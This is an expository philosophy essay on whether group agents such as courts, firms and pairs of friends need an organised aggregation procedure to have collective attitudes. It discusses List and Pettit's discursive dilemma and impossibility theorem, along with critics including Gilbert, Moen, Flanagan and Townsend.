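# Whether Group Agents Need an Organised Aggregation Procedure to Have Collective Attitudes

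## Collective attitudes and the conditions for a group agent

A collective attitude is a belief, desire or intention that people ascribe to a group. People say, for example, that the jury thinks the witness lied, that the government intends to raise fuel duty, or that the couple next door want to move. Economists often model a firm as a single actor with preferences, and theorists of international relations sometimes model states the same way. Philosophers disagree about when such ascriptions are literally true. Much of the disagreement is about whether a group needs some regular way of forming its attitudes out of what its members contribute, or whether people can hold an attitude together without one.

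When five judges hear an appeal, each of them votes, and the court's rules fix how the votes count. The result is the court's decision, even if two of the judges think it mistaken. Suppose instead that one of two friends suggests a walk to the river, the other picks up her coat, and they set off. "They intend to walk to the river" seems as true as "The court intends to hear the case in May", but the friends took no vote, followed no rule, and gave nobody the job of combining their opinions. The pair may have an intention of its own without a procedure like the court's, or the sentence about the friends may mean something different from the sentence about the court.

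An aggregation procedure is any regular process, formal or informal, that turns members' contributions into the group's attitudes. A voting rule is one, and so is a family's habit of letting whoever cooks choose the menu. A procedure can have an aggregator (a person, body or component that carries it out, such as a clerk who counts the votes), but it can also run without one. The question of whether collective attitudes require an organised procedure also arises for AI agents that are run by different firms and interact through messages or markets, with no firm or component combining their views.

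### Attitudes and agents

In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state directed at a way things are or might be. Someone who believes that it is raining takes this to be true, while someone who wants rain favours it whether or not it is raining. An intention goes further than a desire, because someone who intends to walk to the river has settled on doing so and plans around it, for instance by turning down an invitation for the same time.

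In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents over and above the people who compose them. They start from a deliberately minimal notion of an agent, and Vogel sets out its three conditions in *Saying “We” rather than “I”* (2020). An agent has representational states, which depict how things are around it. It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be. It can also process both, so that it intervenes when they don't match. Vogel gives the example of a man who likes to have sweets on his table, sees that there are none, and goes out to buy some.

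Much simpler systems can meet the definition. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot that scans a table top and sets fallen bottles and glasses upright, adjusting its movements to their size, shape and distance. He denies that a sunflower is an agent, although it reliably turns to follow the sun, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through larger changes of circumstance than the angle of the light. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), is not troubled even by thermostats, which he treats as a trivial case. The definition does not require consciousness, and it leaves open what moral standing an agent has. It does not exclude a sufficiently sophisticated robot or a suitably organised group.

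A group agent is a group that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them through its members. This definition can look circular, because the group's own attitudes are those it has as an agent, and it is an agent because it has such attitudes. List gives the functionalist reply that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. A company's beliefs about a project are whatever configurations of its people and processes represent the situation and guide the company's work on it.

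The thin conditions do not include a vote, rule or committee. List's definition of a group agent does require the members to be organised, but it appears to require only that their organisation give the group beliefs, goals and a capacity to act. Anyone who thinks this requires a procedure needs a further argument.

### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Not every collective attitude involves a group agent. List distinguishes three kinds, which ordinary speech tends to run together.

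An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes under some rule, such as the majority's opinion. An example is the attitude reported by "Climate scientists believe that humans are changing the climate". The scientists need not act together or even think of themselves as a group. The person who makes the summary chooses the rule, and a majority count may give a different answer from an average. List holds that there is no fact about the aggregate attitude independent of some such rule.

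An aggregate attitude can emerge without anyone tallying individual attitudes. List's example is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where traders buy and sell bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the candidate a probability *x* of winning expects the bet to pay *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0 = *x* dollars. If she wants the highest expected payoff, she will buy below that price and sell above it. A market price of 60 cents can therefore be treated as the market's degree of belief, 0.6, that the candidate will win. The price is still a summary of many people's bets, and List does not ascribe agency to the market on that basis.

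An attitude is common when every member of a group holds it and all are aware that all hold it. A banknote, for example, keeps its value because people believe that it has value, believe that others believe so, and so on. This endless series of beliefs is hard to achieve, as List illustrates with a well-known puzzle. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a plan but cannot know that it arrived. The second sends back a confirmation but cannot know that the first received it. However many trips the messenger makes, one more level of belief is always missing, so neither general attacks.

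A corporate attitude belongs to the group itself as an agent and guides what the group does. List's example is the decisions of the United States Supreme Court. Corporate attitudes can differ completely from the other kinds of collective attitude. For example, a state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs that most of its citizens have never considered.

The dispute about procedures concerns corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude needs a rule of some kind, but an outside observer can supply it, and a common attitude depends only on the members' mental states. The court example shows how similar aggregate and corporate attitudes can be. A journalist who asks the five judges for their private opinions and finds three in favour of the appellant has discovered an aggregate attitude. If the judges then vote three to two for the appellant, the court has a corporate attitude,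 and the vote commits it in a way that the private opinions did not.

The two friends on a walk are harder to classify. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert says that people who act together form a plural subject, meaning that they hold an attitude together as "we". List puts the attitudes of plural subjects nearest to corporate ones. But he doubts that plural subjects are needed to explain a walk, because common attitudes can already account for how people coordinate. He also objects that positing a new subject for every joint action creates "an unnecessarily rich ontology of subjects".

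### Joint intention

A joint intention is the intention with which several people do one thing together, such as carrying a piano. One could take it to belong to whatever the word "we" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that, on this view, people who act together always form a group that literally intends. The philosopher John Searle rejects this view and places the intention in each individual's mind, in a special "we" form that differs from an ordinary "I intend".

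List and Pettit follow a more economical analysis, which they take from Michael Bratman and which builds the joint intention out of ordinary individual attitudes. Vogel gives their four conditions, which apply to the friends as follows:

1. Shared goal: each friend promotes the goal that the two of them walk to the river.
2. Individual contribution: each intends to do her part in the walk.
3. Interdependence: each forms her intention partly because she believes that the other has formed one too.
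4. Common awareness: each believes that the first three conditions hold.

Interdependence distinguishes the friends from two strangers who happen to be walking to the same river at the same pace. Every clause of the analysis describes one person's mind, and none mentions a procedure or a group that intends. If the analysis is right, "they intend to walk to the river" can be true when the two friends are the only subjects.

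Joint intention is also not enough for group agency as List and Pettit understand it. Pettit gives the example of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. No one can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain, which is the obvious plan. They act jointly, and Pettit allows that one can ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to them in that situation. But they have no settled way of working out what to do in a different one. If there had been a life raft on the beach, Pettit thinks one could only guess what these individuals would have come up with, because nothing in the group's organisation fixes an answer. Vogel reports that List and Pettit also leave room for group agents without joint intentions, although they concentrate on those that have them.

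Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) contains cases with even less structure than the beach. Gina asks Harry, "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and he answers "Sure", after which Gina can properly tell a third person that they intend to go. In another case, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details of the trip. Gilbert counts Jake and Kirsten as sharing an intention although they have made no agreement. Such cases most strongly challenge the idea that a group must have a procedure before it can intend anything, but whether they refute it depends on what "must" means.

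### What "needing a procedure" can mean

The claim might be that having a procedure is part of having a group attitude, as having a spouse is part of being married. On this constitutive reading, two friends without a procedure would have no attitude as a pair, however well they got on and however much an observer knew about them. List comes close to this view when he makes a collective's standing as a group agent depend on its organisational structure and decision-making procedures, and admits only "sufficiently structured" collectives as candidates. A defender of the constitutive reading has to show that nothing else could do what the procedure does. The case of Gina and Harry directly challenges this reading, provided that their intention belongs to the pair and is not just two people's intentions that fit together.

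A more modest claim is that a group without a procedure cannot stay coherent. Procedures would then be necessary for keeping collective attitudes coherent, without being part of what it is to have them. The best-known support for this claim is that majority voting can leave a group with contradictory beliefs even when each member is consistent. But the need for a procedure varies from group to group. List himself observes that common attitudes inherit the consistency of the members, because every member holds them. For example, two friends who agree about everything relevant to their walk run no risk of contradiction while they continue to agree.

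Coherence is also not enough to make a group an agent. Suppose a bet on some outcome and a bet against it each pay a dollar if they win. If the two together cost less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and be sure of a profit, and such trades tend to push the combined price back to a dollar. List regards the resulting coherence as a by-product of the traders' incentives. The coherence reading yields a condition on group agency only with the further premise that an agent must be at least minimally rational, which List accepts. Even then, the condition is only as strong as the claim that unorganised groups cannot keep their attitudes coherent, which is more plausible for a parliament than for two people on a short walk.

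The claim can also be that without a procedure, observers have no good evidence for ascribing an attitude to the group. List thinks we presume that a human being is an agent unless we find persistent, global irrationality, whereas the burden of proof is on whoever asserts that a group is an agent. A stampede moves as a mass, but the best explanation is that many individuals are reacting to one another. Behaviour can also mislead in subtler ways. List cites research on campus drinking in which students believed that others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. Someone who watched only the parties might think the students liked heavy drinking when many of them did not.

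Knowing the procedure would help such an observer, but on this evidential reading a group might still have an attitude that nobody was in a position to ascribe. List's test is whether one can explain the group's pattern of behaviour systematically enough as the product of beliefs and desires. A long enough record of behaviour could in principle meet this test even if no one had found the procedure behind it.

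### Two families of accounts

On procedure accounts, chiefly List and Pettit's, a group has attitudes of its own only if it is organised to form coherent attitudes from its members' contributions and the members act on those attitudes. The court meets this condition, while the friends have a joint intention but are not a group agent.

On plural-subject accounts, chiefly those of Gilbert and Hans Bernhard Schmid, people can hold an attitude together as "we" without any such organisation, as the friends do when they set off for the river. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create together and no party can cancel alone. Schmid explains it by self-authorisation, the authority a subject has over what it intends because it makes up its own mind.

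## Why majority voting can leave a group with inconsistent attitudes

Legal scholars noticed that majority votes in courts with several judges can contradict one another even when each judge is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proves that the problem affects many kinds of group and many voting rules besides majority rule.

### A court that contradicts itself

In an example that List and Pettit take from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if a valid contract was in place (p) and her behaviour was of a kind that would breach it (q), so finding her liable means accepting "p and q". The judges vote as follows.

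| | Valid contract? (p) | Breach? (q) | Liable? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge 1 accepts both findings and so the verdict that follows from them. Judge 2 thinks there was a valid contract and the defendant kept to it. Judge 3 thinks she did what such a contract would forbid, but that no valid contract existed. If the court adopted the majority view on every question, however, it would inconsistently hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that she is not liable.

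The contradiction arises because different people make up each majority. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract, while Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach. Only Judge 1 belongs to both, and her vote alone is not a majority for liability.

Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that derives its view on one matter from its views on others. The votes can take place on different days. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, its first two decisions commit it to those cuts, but a majority may well vote against them.

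The court and the party must either follow the majority of their members on every question and risk contradicting themselves, or keep their views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that some rule other than majority voting would avoid the choice. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more members who judge a set of connected propositions, including at least p, q, "p and q" and their negations. A judgment here is a plain yes or no and does not come in degrees. An aggregation function is a fixed rule that takes all the members' judgments and returns one set of judgments for the group, always the same set for the same input. List and Pettit place three conditions on it:

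- Universal domain: the function works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent. It may not break down when the members happen to disagree in an awkward pattern.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's judgments would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people support p and q, the group must treat p and q alike.

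The group's judgments must also be complete and consistent. They are complete if, for every proposition under discussion, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation. They are consistent if everything the group accepts could be true together. List and Pettit use "consistent" in a weaker sense, which excludes only explicit pairs such as p and "not p". Even the court's majority views are consistent in that sense, so List and Pettit add a requirement of deductive closure, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows logically from the other things it accepts. For complete sets of judgments, weak consistency and deductive closure together are equivalent to consistency in the stronger sense.

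The theorem is that no aggregation function meets all these conditions. In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both.

Suppose first that a group has an odd number n of members, with n at least 3. One member accepts both p and q, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. Of the remaining n − 3 members, half accept both and half reject both. Two of the first three members and half of the rest support p, which makes 2 + (n − 3)/2 = (n + 1)/2 supporters. By the same count, q also has (n + 1)/2. The two members who accept only one of p and q support "not both", as do the (n − 3)/2 who reject both, which again makes (n + 1)/2.

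The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that p is true, that q is true, and that they are not both true. If it rejects them, it must accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q" to be complete, which is also contradictory. With three members, nobody is left over, and the pattern is the same as the court's.

If n is even, half the members may accept p and half reject it, so that p and "not p" have equal support. The group is then inconsistent if it accepts both and incomplete if it accepts neither. The theorem does not depend on such ties, because it also holds when n is odd.

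The proof does not assume a simple majority, so a rule that requires two thirds, or even one that lets a minority prevail, must also fail in some cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved a similar result for rules that combine people's rankings of options. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes Arrow's result as the most famous of the impossibility results.

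Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit call it demanding. The law makes the verdict depend on the findings about the contract and the breach, so it is not obvious why a court should settle the verdict in the same way as the findings.

### Ways out

Groups combine their members' judgments all the time, and Slavkovik explains that this is still possible despite an impossibility result. The result means that there are too many ways to do it, each with some defect, and that they may lead to different decisions.

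The most natural way for the court to avoid inconsistency is to give up systematicity. With a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on the contract and the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results. Both findings pass by two votes to one, so the court holds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think that she is not. With a conclusion-based procedure, the judges reason privately and vote only on liability. They find the defendant not liable by two votes to one, but the court takes no position on whether there was a contract or a breach, so it gives up completeness as well.

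A premise-based procedure can lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, imagines three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from the airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. One doubts its safety, another its speed and the third its views, so each thinks that they should not take it. But a majority of two to one accepts each condition, so under the premise-based procedure they take the train. Roth points out that each traveller then acts against what her own judgments require.

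A sequential priority procedure extends the idea to any order of questions. The group takes the propositions one by one and votes on each, unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer, in which case it accepts what follows from them. The political party would proceed in this way if it treated its January and June decisions as binding in September. The procedure keeps the group consistent, but the order can decide the result. The same three judges, with the same opinions, produce three different sets of judgments:

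| Order of questions | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | yes | yes | yes |
| Contract, liability, breach | yes | no | no |
| Breach, liability, contract | no | yes | no |

In the second row, for example, the judges find that there was a contract and then vote against liability. These decisions imply that there was no breach, so the court accepts this even though two judges think there was one. Legal doctrine gives a court some reason to vote on the findings before liability. Other groups may have no such reason to choose one order over another because, as List and Pettit observe, people differ over which propositions are premises and which are conclusions.

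A distance-based rule does not need an order. In its simplest form, it counts how often each consistent set of judgments the group could adopt disagrees with the members' judgments, and chooses the set with the fewest disagreements. The court has four candidates. "Contract, breach, liable" agrees with Judge 1 on everything and differs from each of the other judges on two questions, which makes four disagreements. "Contract, no breach, not liable" and "no contract, breach, not liable" also have four each, while "no contract, no breach, not liable" has five. The rule therefore leaves a three-way tie, which the court would have to break in some other way.

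Groups can also keep systematicity and give up something else. For instance, they can give up anonymity and let one person decide. If the court always adopted Judge 2's opinions, it would be as consistent as she is. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which someone decides only when the votes conflict and the other members can appeal. They think company directors have roughly this kind of authority, with a shareholder revolt as the last resort.

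A group that gives up completeness can leave some questions open. If there are k questions, it can accept an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose each accepted answer, so the opponents of all the accepted answers together cannot make up the whole group. At least one member therefore supports every accepted answer, and since her attitudes are consistent, the group's are too. The court has three questions, so an answer would need the support of more than two thirds of its judges, which means all three. With the votes in the table, it would decide nothing. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

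Universal domain is the condition to drop if the members' opinions reliably fall into a convenient pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identifies one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. Members are aligned in this way if they can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority views are the same as hers.

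The three judges cannot line up like this. Judge 3 would have to stand at one end because of the vote on the contract, and Judge 2 at the other because of the vote on the breach. Judge 1 would then be in the middle with opponents on both sides, since she alone thinks the defendant liable. If Judge 3 also believed there was no breach, the order 1, 2, 3 would work. Majority voting would then give the court Judge 2's opinions that there was a contract, no breach and no liability.

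Discussion might bring members into such an order, although List and Pettit note that deliberation does not always make opinions converge. A group can also take a non-binding straw vote on each question and, if the results conflict, discuss which of them to give up and vote again. Given the results in the table, the judges might conclude that the evidence for a contract was weaker than they had thought, or they might agree that the court should accept liability even though two of them personally doubt it. This feedback procedure can produce a consistent outcome without a formula for choosing which majority view to give up. It is not an aggregation function, because two courts with identical straw votes may have different discussions and reach different decisions.

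### How the group's attitudes depend on its members'

Suppose the judges in two courts hold exactly the opinions in the first table. One court uses the premise-based procedure and finds the defendant liable, while the other uses the conclusion-based procedure and does not. A court's view therefore depends on how it combines its members' judgments, as well as on what those judgments are.

Even when we know the procedure, the members' votes on a question may not determine the group's answer to it. Suppose that, in the premise-based court, Judge 3 changes her mind and now thinks that there was neither a contract nor a breach. She still thinks that the defendant is not liable. But a majority no longer finds a breach, so the court changes its verdict to not liable, even though no judge has changed her opinion on liability.

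One kind of fact supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. List uses the term "propositionwise supervenience" for cases where members' attitudes on a proposition fix the collective attitude on that same proposition. An aggregate attitude such as the majority opinion supervenes in this way once someone has chosen the rule, but the premise-based verdict does not. List therefore proposes that corporate attitudes supervene holistically, meaning that members' attitudes on many connected propositions, or their other contributions, fix the group's attitude on one proposition, while their attitudes on that proposition alone do not. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, also argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition.

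The word "generally" is needed because the 2002 theorem does not rule out every exception. Systematicity requires that the votes on each proposition decide that proposition, and that they do so by the same rule every time. A court could meet the first requirement but not the second by finding against the defendant on a question only if all three judges do, and for her otherwise. Given the votes in the table, it would find no contract, no breach and no liability. Its findings would always be consistent, because all the judges accept liability exactly when they all accept both contract and breach. Yet it would decide each question solely by the votes on that question, as would a court that followed Judge 2 on every question.

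List allows for such special cases. Whether they exist depends partly on how the propositions are connected. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2009) refers to results that identify the sets of propositions for which this kind of aggregation is possible. One should therefore expect holistic supervenience in a group that handles many connected questions and gives no member or answer a built-in advantage, but a group can be rational without it.

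List also concludes that corporate attitudes supervene on members' contributions but are not straightforwardly reducible to them. He compares this to how, on some views, mental states depend on the brain but are not reducible to its states. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that irreducibility does not follow from holistic dependence. The premise-based court gives this objection some support, since anyone who knows the procedure and the votes on the two findings can work out the verdict. The votes on liability are not enough for this, but all the information needed is about the judges and the rule they follow.

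### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about yes-or-no judgments. Degrees of belief behave differently, because averaging coherent probabilities separately for each proposition always gives coherent probabilities. If each "yes" in the first table counts as a probability of 1 and each "no" as 0, the judges' averages are 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for both together, which are coherent. But the court would still have to turn its 1/3 into a verdict, so groups that must act on definite answers cannot avoid the dilemma simply by averaging.

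The theorem also does not imply that contradictions are common. Universal domain covers every possible combination of opinions, so a failure on one is enough for the proof. The proof cannot show how often actual groups without a procedure, including those whose members have only a joint commitment, contradict themselves.

The theorem also does not show that groups have minds. Roth argues that the dilemma can at most answer the objection that group attitudes merely summarise members' attitudes. A defender of group minds would still need a separate argument that talk of group minds is indispensable, either to explain what happens in society or to guide people who act together.

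Finally, the theorem shows that no function from members' judgments to group judgments can satisfy all of List and Pettit's conditions. It does not imply that a group needs an aggregation function to have attitudes. The court that discusses its straw votes has no such function, but it can still reach a verdict. The two friends who set off for the river never submitted separate judgments to combine. If they lack an intention as a pair, the reason has to come from an account of what group attitudes are.

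## The view that group agency requires an organised procedure

List and Pettit hold that an agent's attitudes have to fit together well enough to guide what it does. They think a group's attitudes will do so reliably only if the group is suitably organised.

### From rationality to organisation

Pettit gave the argument its shortest form in *Collective Intentions* (2001). Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, quotes it, and in plainer words it runs as follows:

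1. Nothing has intentions unless it is at least minimally rational.
2. A group can be minimally rational only if it collectivises reason.
3. So only groups that collectivise reason can properly have intentions.

A group collectivises reason when it keeps its group judgments consistent with one another, even if this sometimes means overruling most of its members. The political party would do this if it accepted spending cuts in September because its earlier decisions on tax and defence required them.

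The demand for rationality has a practical basis. Townsend (2013) explains in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that Pettit has three kinds of standard in mind: an agent should believe what the evidence favours, its attitudes should not contradict one another, and it should act on them. Pettit thinks that agents generally do better as agents by meeting these standards. For example, a haulage firm could not plan a route if it believed both that a bridge would bear its lorries and that it would not.

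List adds that a group whose behaviour makes no sense in terms of beliefs and desires is normally not an agent at all, rather than an irrational one. But he doesn't require groups to be more rational than people, who are still agents even though they neglect base rates and change their choices when someone rewords the options. A court can therefore contradict itself occasionally and still be an agent.

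The second premise, which rests mainly on List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, is harder to defend. Flanagan takes collectivising reason to rule out forming intentions by a fixed rule such as majority voting, and he doubts that the premise follows from the theorem. The theorem shows that such rules are liable to produce inconsistencies, but not that every intention they produce must be irrational.

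List's own version is more careful. He says that majority attitudes could not "generally" serve as a basis for agency, because a group agent has to stay consistent as its members' opinions vary. A court whose judges happened to agree on everything for ten years has been consistent, but nothing about the court would have kept it consistent if they had disagreed. List therefore counts only structured groups as agents.

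### How much organisation is enough

In *Joint Actions and Group Agents* (2006), which Townsend quotes, Pettit and David Schweikard describe a fairly elaborate way of founding a group agent. The members act jointly to adopt some common goals and a procedure for identifying later ones. They also adopt a body of judgments to guide action and procedures for developing it, and they settle who will act for the group on each occasion. A new housing cooperative might do all this at its first meeting.

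In other passages, List requires less. He writes that an organisation's beliefs and desires "typically" come from committees, boards and the like, which leaves room for other arrangements. He also stresses that the Supreme Court, Apple and the United Kingdom form their attitudes very differently. But he excludes random collections, such as the people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment.

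List and Pettit do not insist on a mechanical rule either. In their 2012 replies to critics in *Episteme*, they denied that premise-based voting had ever been their default and pointed out that real groups use less mechanical methods. Pettit had already given a reason to prefer such methods. When someone notices that her beliefs imply something implausible, it may be more rational to give up one of them than to accept the implication. A party that voted in strict sequence could not do this. If it learned in September that the spending cuts would close hospitals, it would have to make them anyway, whereas a party that took straw votes could reconsider the tax cut.

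List and Pettit call an organisation like the second party's "functionally inexplicit". Its decisions may seem in hindsight to have followed a rule, but nobody could have written that rule down beforehand.

Pettit also distinguishes rationality from reasoning. A simple animal can be rational because of how it is built, without asking whether its beliefs are consistent, whereas people can ask this and correct any inconsistencies they find. By analogy, an organisation could be minimally rational because its departments happen to fit together well, with nobody checking its judgments as a whole. Pettit expects groups to need reasoning if they are to be robustly rational, but the thin definition of an agent does not require it.

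With a threshold this low, it is less clear that the two friends fall below it. Suppose they settle every outing in the same way: one proposes, the other agrees or objects, and they talk until both are content. This informal method counts as an aggregation procedure. If they had only just met on a single walk, they would have no settled way of deciding what to do if the path were flooded. For small groups, then, the requirement is more about whether their way of deciding would carry over to new circumstances than about votes and rules.

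List and Pettit also allow for group agents without joint intentions. In a smuggling network, for example, each recruit might do one small job for pay, know only the person who hired him, and be unaware that the network exists. The recruits would have no joint intention, because they would not share a goal or know of one another's intentions. But the network could still satisfy List's definition if its structure combined their reports into a representation of the border and coordinated their errands. He holds that members may share at most a commitment to some "sub-plan", and that they can contribute to the group's attitudes through something other than their own attitudes. A group can therefore be organised without a joint intention, and it can also have a joint intention with little organisation, like the people who form a human chain on the beach.

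### French and Collins

Peter French, in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), ties a corporation's intentions to what he calls its internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the board vote on mergers, and others come from the corporation's established policies. In French's example, three executives decide whether Gulf Oil will join a uranium cartel. Whatever private reasons they have, the decision is Gulf Oil's if they make it in their official roles and it carries out company policy.

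Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a group can have moral duties of its own only if it has a group-level decision-making procedure and its members commit, at least tacitly, to the results. The procedure must draw on what members do, but it must be distinct from the way any of them decides for herself. Members must also act to carry out the group's decisions. People who merely share a goal and respond to one another form what she calls a coalition, which has no duties as a group.

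French's account suits companies with organisational charts and policies, but it applies poorly to a reading circle that runs on habit. Collins can count the reading circle as a group agent if its members are committed to its way of deciding. She would exclude the smuggling network, because its recruits cannot commit to a procedure they have never heard of. List and Pettit can include both, because their test is whether a group's organisation produces attitudes that guide its action.

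### Whether group agents are fictions

List and Pettit see a "surprising degree of autonomy" in groups, because the same opinions can lead to different verdicts under different procedures. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, replies that individuals control the result throughout. He relies on a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit accept, that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than one needs to understand its behaviour.

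The three judges illustrate his point. If they vote honestly on the contract and the breach, the court finds the defendant liable, although Judges 2 and 3 disagree. But if Judge 2 cares mostly about the verdict, she can vote that there was no contract, against her real opinion, and the defendant wins. Suppose instead that the court votes only on liability, and Judge 2 cares most that the court recognises the contract. She can vote for liability, which implies that there was a contract, and the defendant loses. In each case her priorities determine the outcome, not the procedure.

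Whoever sets the agenda has even more influence. A presiding judge who wants the defendant to win can put only the question of liability to the vote. Moen argues that such opportunities nearly always exist, citing a theorem that Dietrich and List published in 2007. They showed that, on connected questions, the dictatorship of one person is the only rule that always gives consistent and complete results, responds to members' votes in the right direction and cannot be manipulated.

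Moen concludes that a group agent is at most a useful fiction. Saying "The firm wants to expand" can be convenient shorthand, give a collective decision more weight, or help with prediction, but for Moen the real agents are the firm's members. Pettit had argued that explaining a group through its members would miss the patterns that matter, just as explaining a person through her neurons would. Moen answers that members, unlike neurons, can scheme, so anyone who ignores their motives will misunderstand the group.

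This is a serious difficulty for the claim that group agents are indispensable to explanation, but not a decisive one. Moen infers from a judge's honest vote on the findings that she cares more about the findings than about the verdict. But she may vote honestly because she thinks it is her duty, a possibility Moen mentions in the case of someone who sets the agenda. Her priorities among outcomes then do not explain why the court found for one side, so the explanation has to include the procedure, which judges often inherit from people long dead.

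A group can also behave consistently while its members scheme. A company may pay its suppliers on time for decades while its directors plot against one another and leave. Its accounts and past conduct are a better guide to whether it will pay next month than the directors' rivalries are. On the interpretive view of agency that Pettit borrows from Daniel Dennett, a system that one can reliably understand in this way is an agent, whatever its parts are like.

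Moen's argument does not support the view that unorganised groups can be agents either. If it succeeds, the court has no attitudes of its own, and the friends still have none as a pair.

### Whether group intentions must be rational

Flanagan accepts that groups have intentions but denies that these are always rational. He takes the theorem to show that the group intentions people ascribe cannot all be both rational and determined by a rule. List and Pettit keep rationality and conclude that some group intentions are not determined by a rule. Flanagan points out that they must also assume that one can identify a group's intention without knowing a rule that links it to the members' attitudes.

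He rejects this assumption because groups cannot speak for themselves. We can usually find out what a person intends by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain. A prime minister's press officer can pass on what she has told him about her intentions. A company's press officer has no such source, because no one knows the company's intentions in the way the prime minister knows her own. We have only the members' votes or statements, and to work out the group's intention from these we need to know how they count.

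Flanagan's evidence is that people attribute a decision to a court based on the judges' votes on the outcome, even when the judges' published reasons show that a majority rejected each ground for it. The United States Supreme Court decided *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949) in this way, and Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

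Flanagan keeps a minimal standard of rationality. Suppose a committee prefers a park to a library, a library to a car park, and a car park to a park, each time by a majority. He thinks people would hesitate to say the committee intends to build any of them. He therefore requires a group's intention to be free of such cycles, but not to fit the group's beliefs.

List can partly accommodate the court cases, because he tolerates local irrationality. A court that sometimes decides against its own findings can still be an agent if most of what it does makes sense. He can also answer that conduct is evidence of a group's attitudes. Flanagan doubts that behaviour without testimony could reveal something as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract. But when a firm buys land, trains drivers and orders lorries, an observer can reasonably conclude that it intends to open a depot, even if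 she has never seen its articles of association.

One point about a group's individual decisions survives. When members disagree, an observer often cannot tell what the group has decided unless she knows how it counts their votes. So procedures matter for a reason that does not depend on rationality. This reason does not apply to the friends, because Flanagan's argument concerns groups whose members disagree. He accepts that a group can also act when every participant wills the shared activity, and gives the example of a couple walking on a beach.

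### Whether a group must already be an agent to organise itself

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend asks who makes them. On Townsend's reading of Pettit, the members first come under pressure to make their collective judgments consistent, and then respond by adopting a suitable way of deciding. If it is the group that responds, it must already be an agent, and the account is circular.

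Townsend thinks that Pettit can explain the pressure towards consistency. He imagines a television station asking three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two of them want the diving, but a majority opposes dropping *Game of Thrones*, and a different majority opposes dropping *Mad Men*. This contradiction is a problem for the station but not for the viewers, who have no shared project that it could spoil. It would become their problem if they bought the station together. Judges already have a shared project, and their joint intention to carry it out gives each of them a reason to care about consistency before any group agent exists.

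Townsend finds the circularity in the response. Someone might wish to discover purely by accident that her partner is unfaithful, but she cannot intend to, because if she took steps to find out, the discovery would not be accidental. Townsend thinks members are in a similar position when they try to collectivise reason. They would have to stop acting as independent agents in their group roles and become parts of a larger mind, and he does not think people can intend to do that. Pettit's remarks on reasoning make the problem worse, because if reasoning is something an agent does to improve its own rationality, then a straw vote seems to be the work of a group agent that already exists.

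Pettit and Schweikard's best answer is that the members only have to set up the procedure, which they can do by joint action. The members of the housing cooperative can agree to meet monthly and to reopen earlier decisions that conflict. None of them has to intend anything as mysterious as becoming part of someone else's mind. Townsend's comparison with the accidental discovery also seems strained, since people knowingly take on roles that constrain them. A judge who applies a finding she voted against still acts for her own reasons, such as respect for the court.

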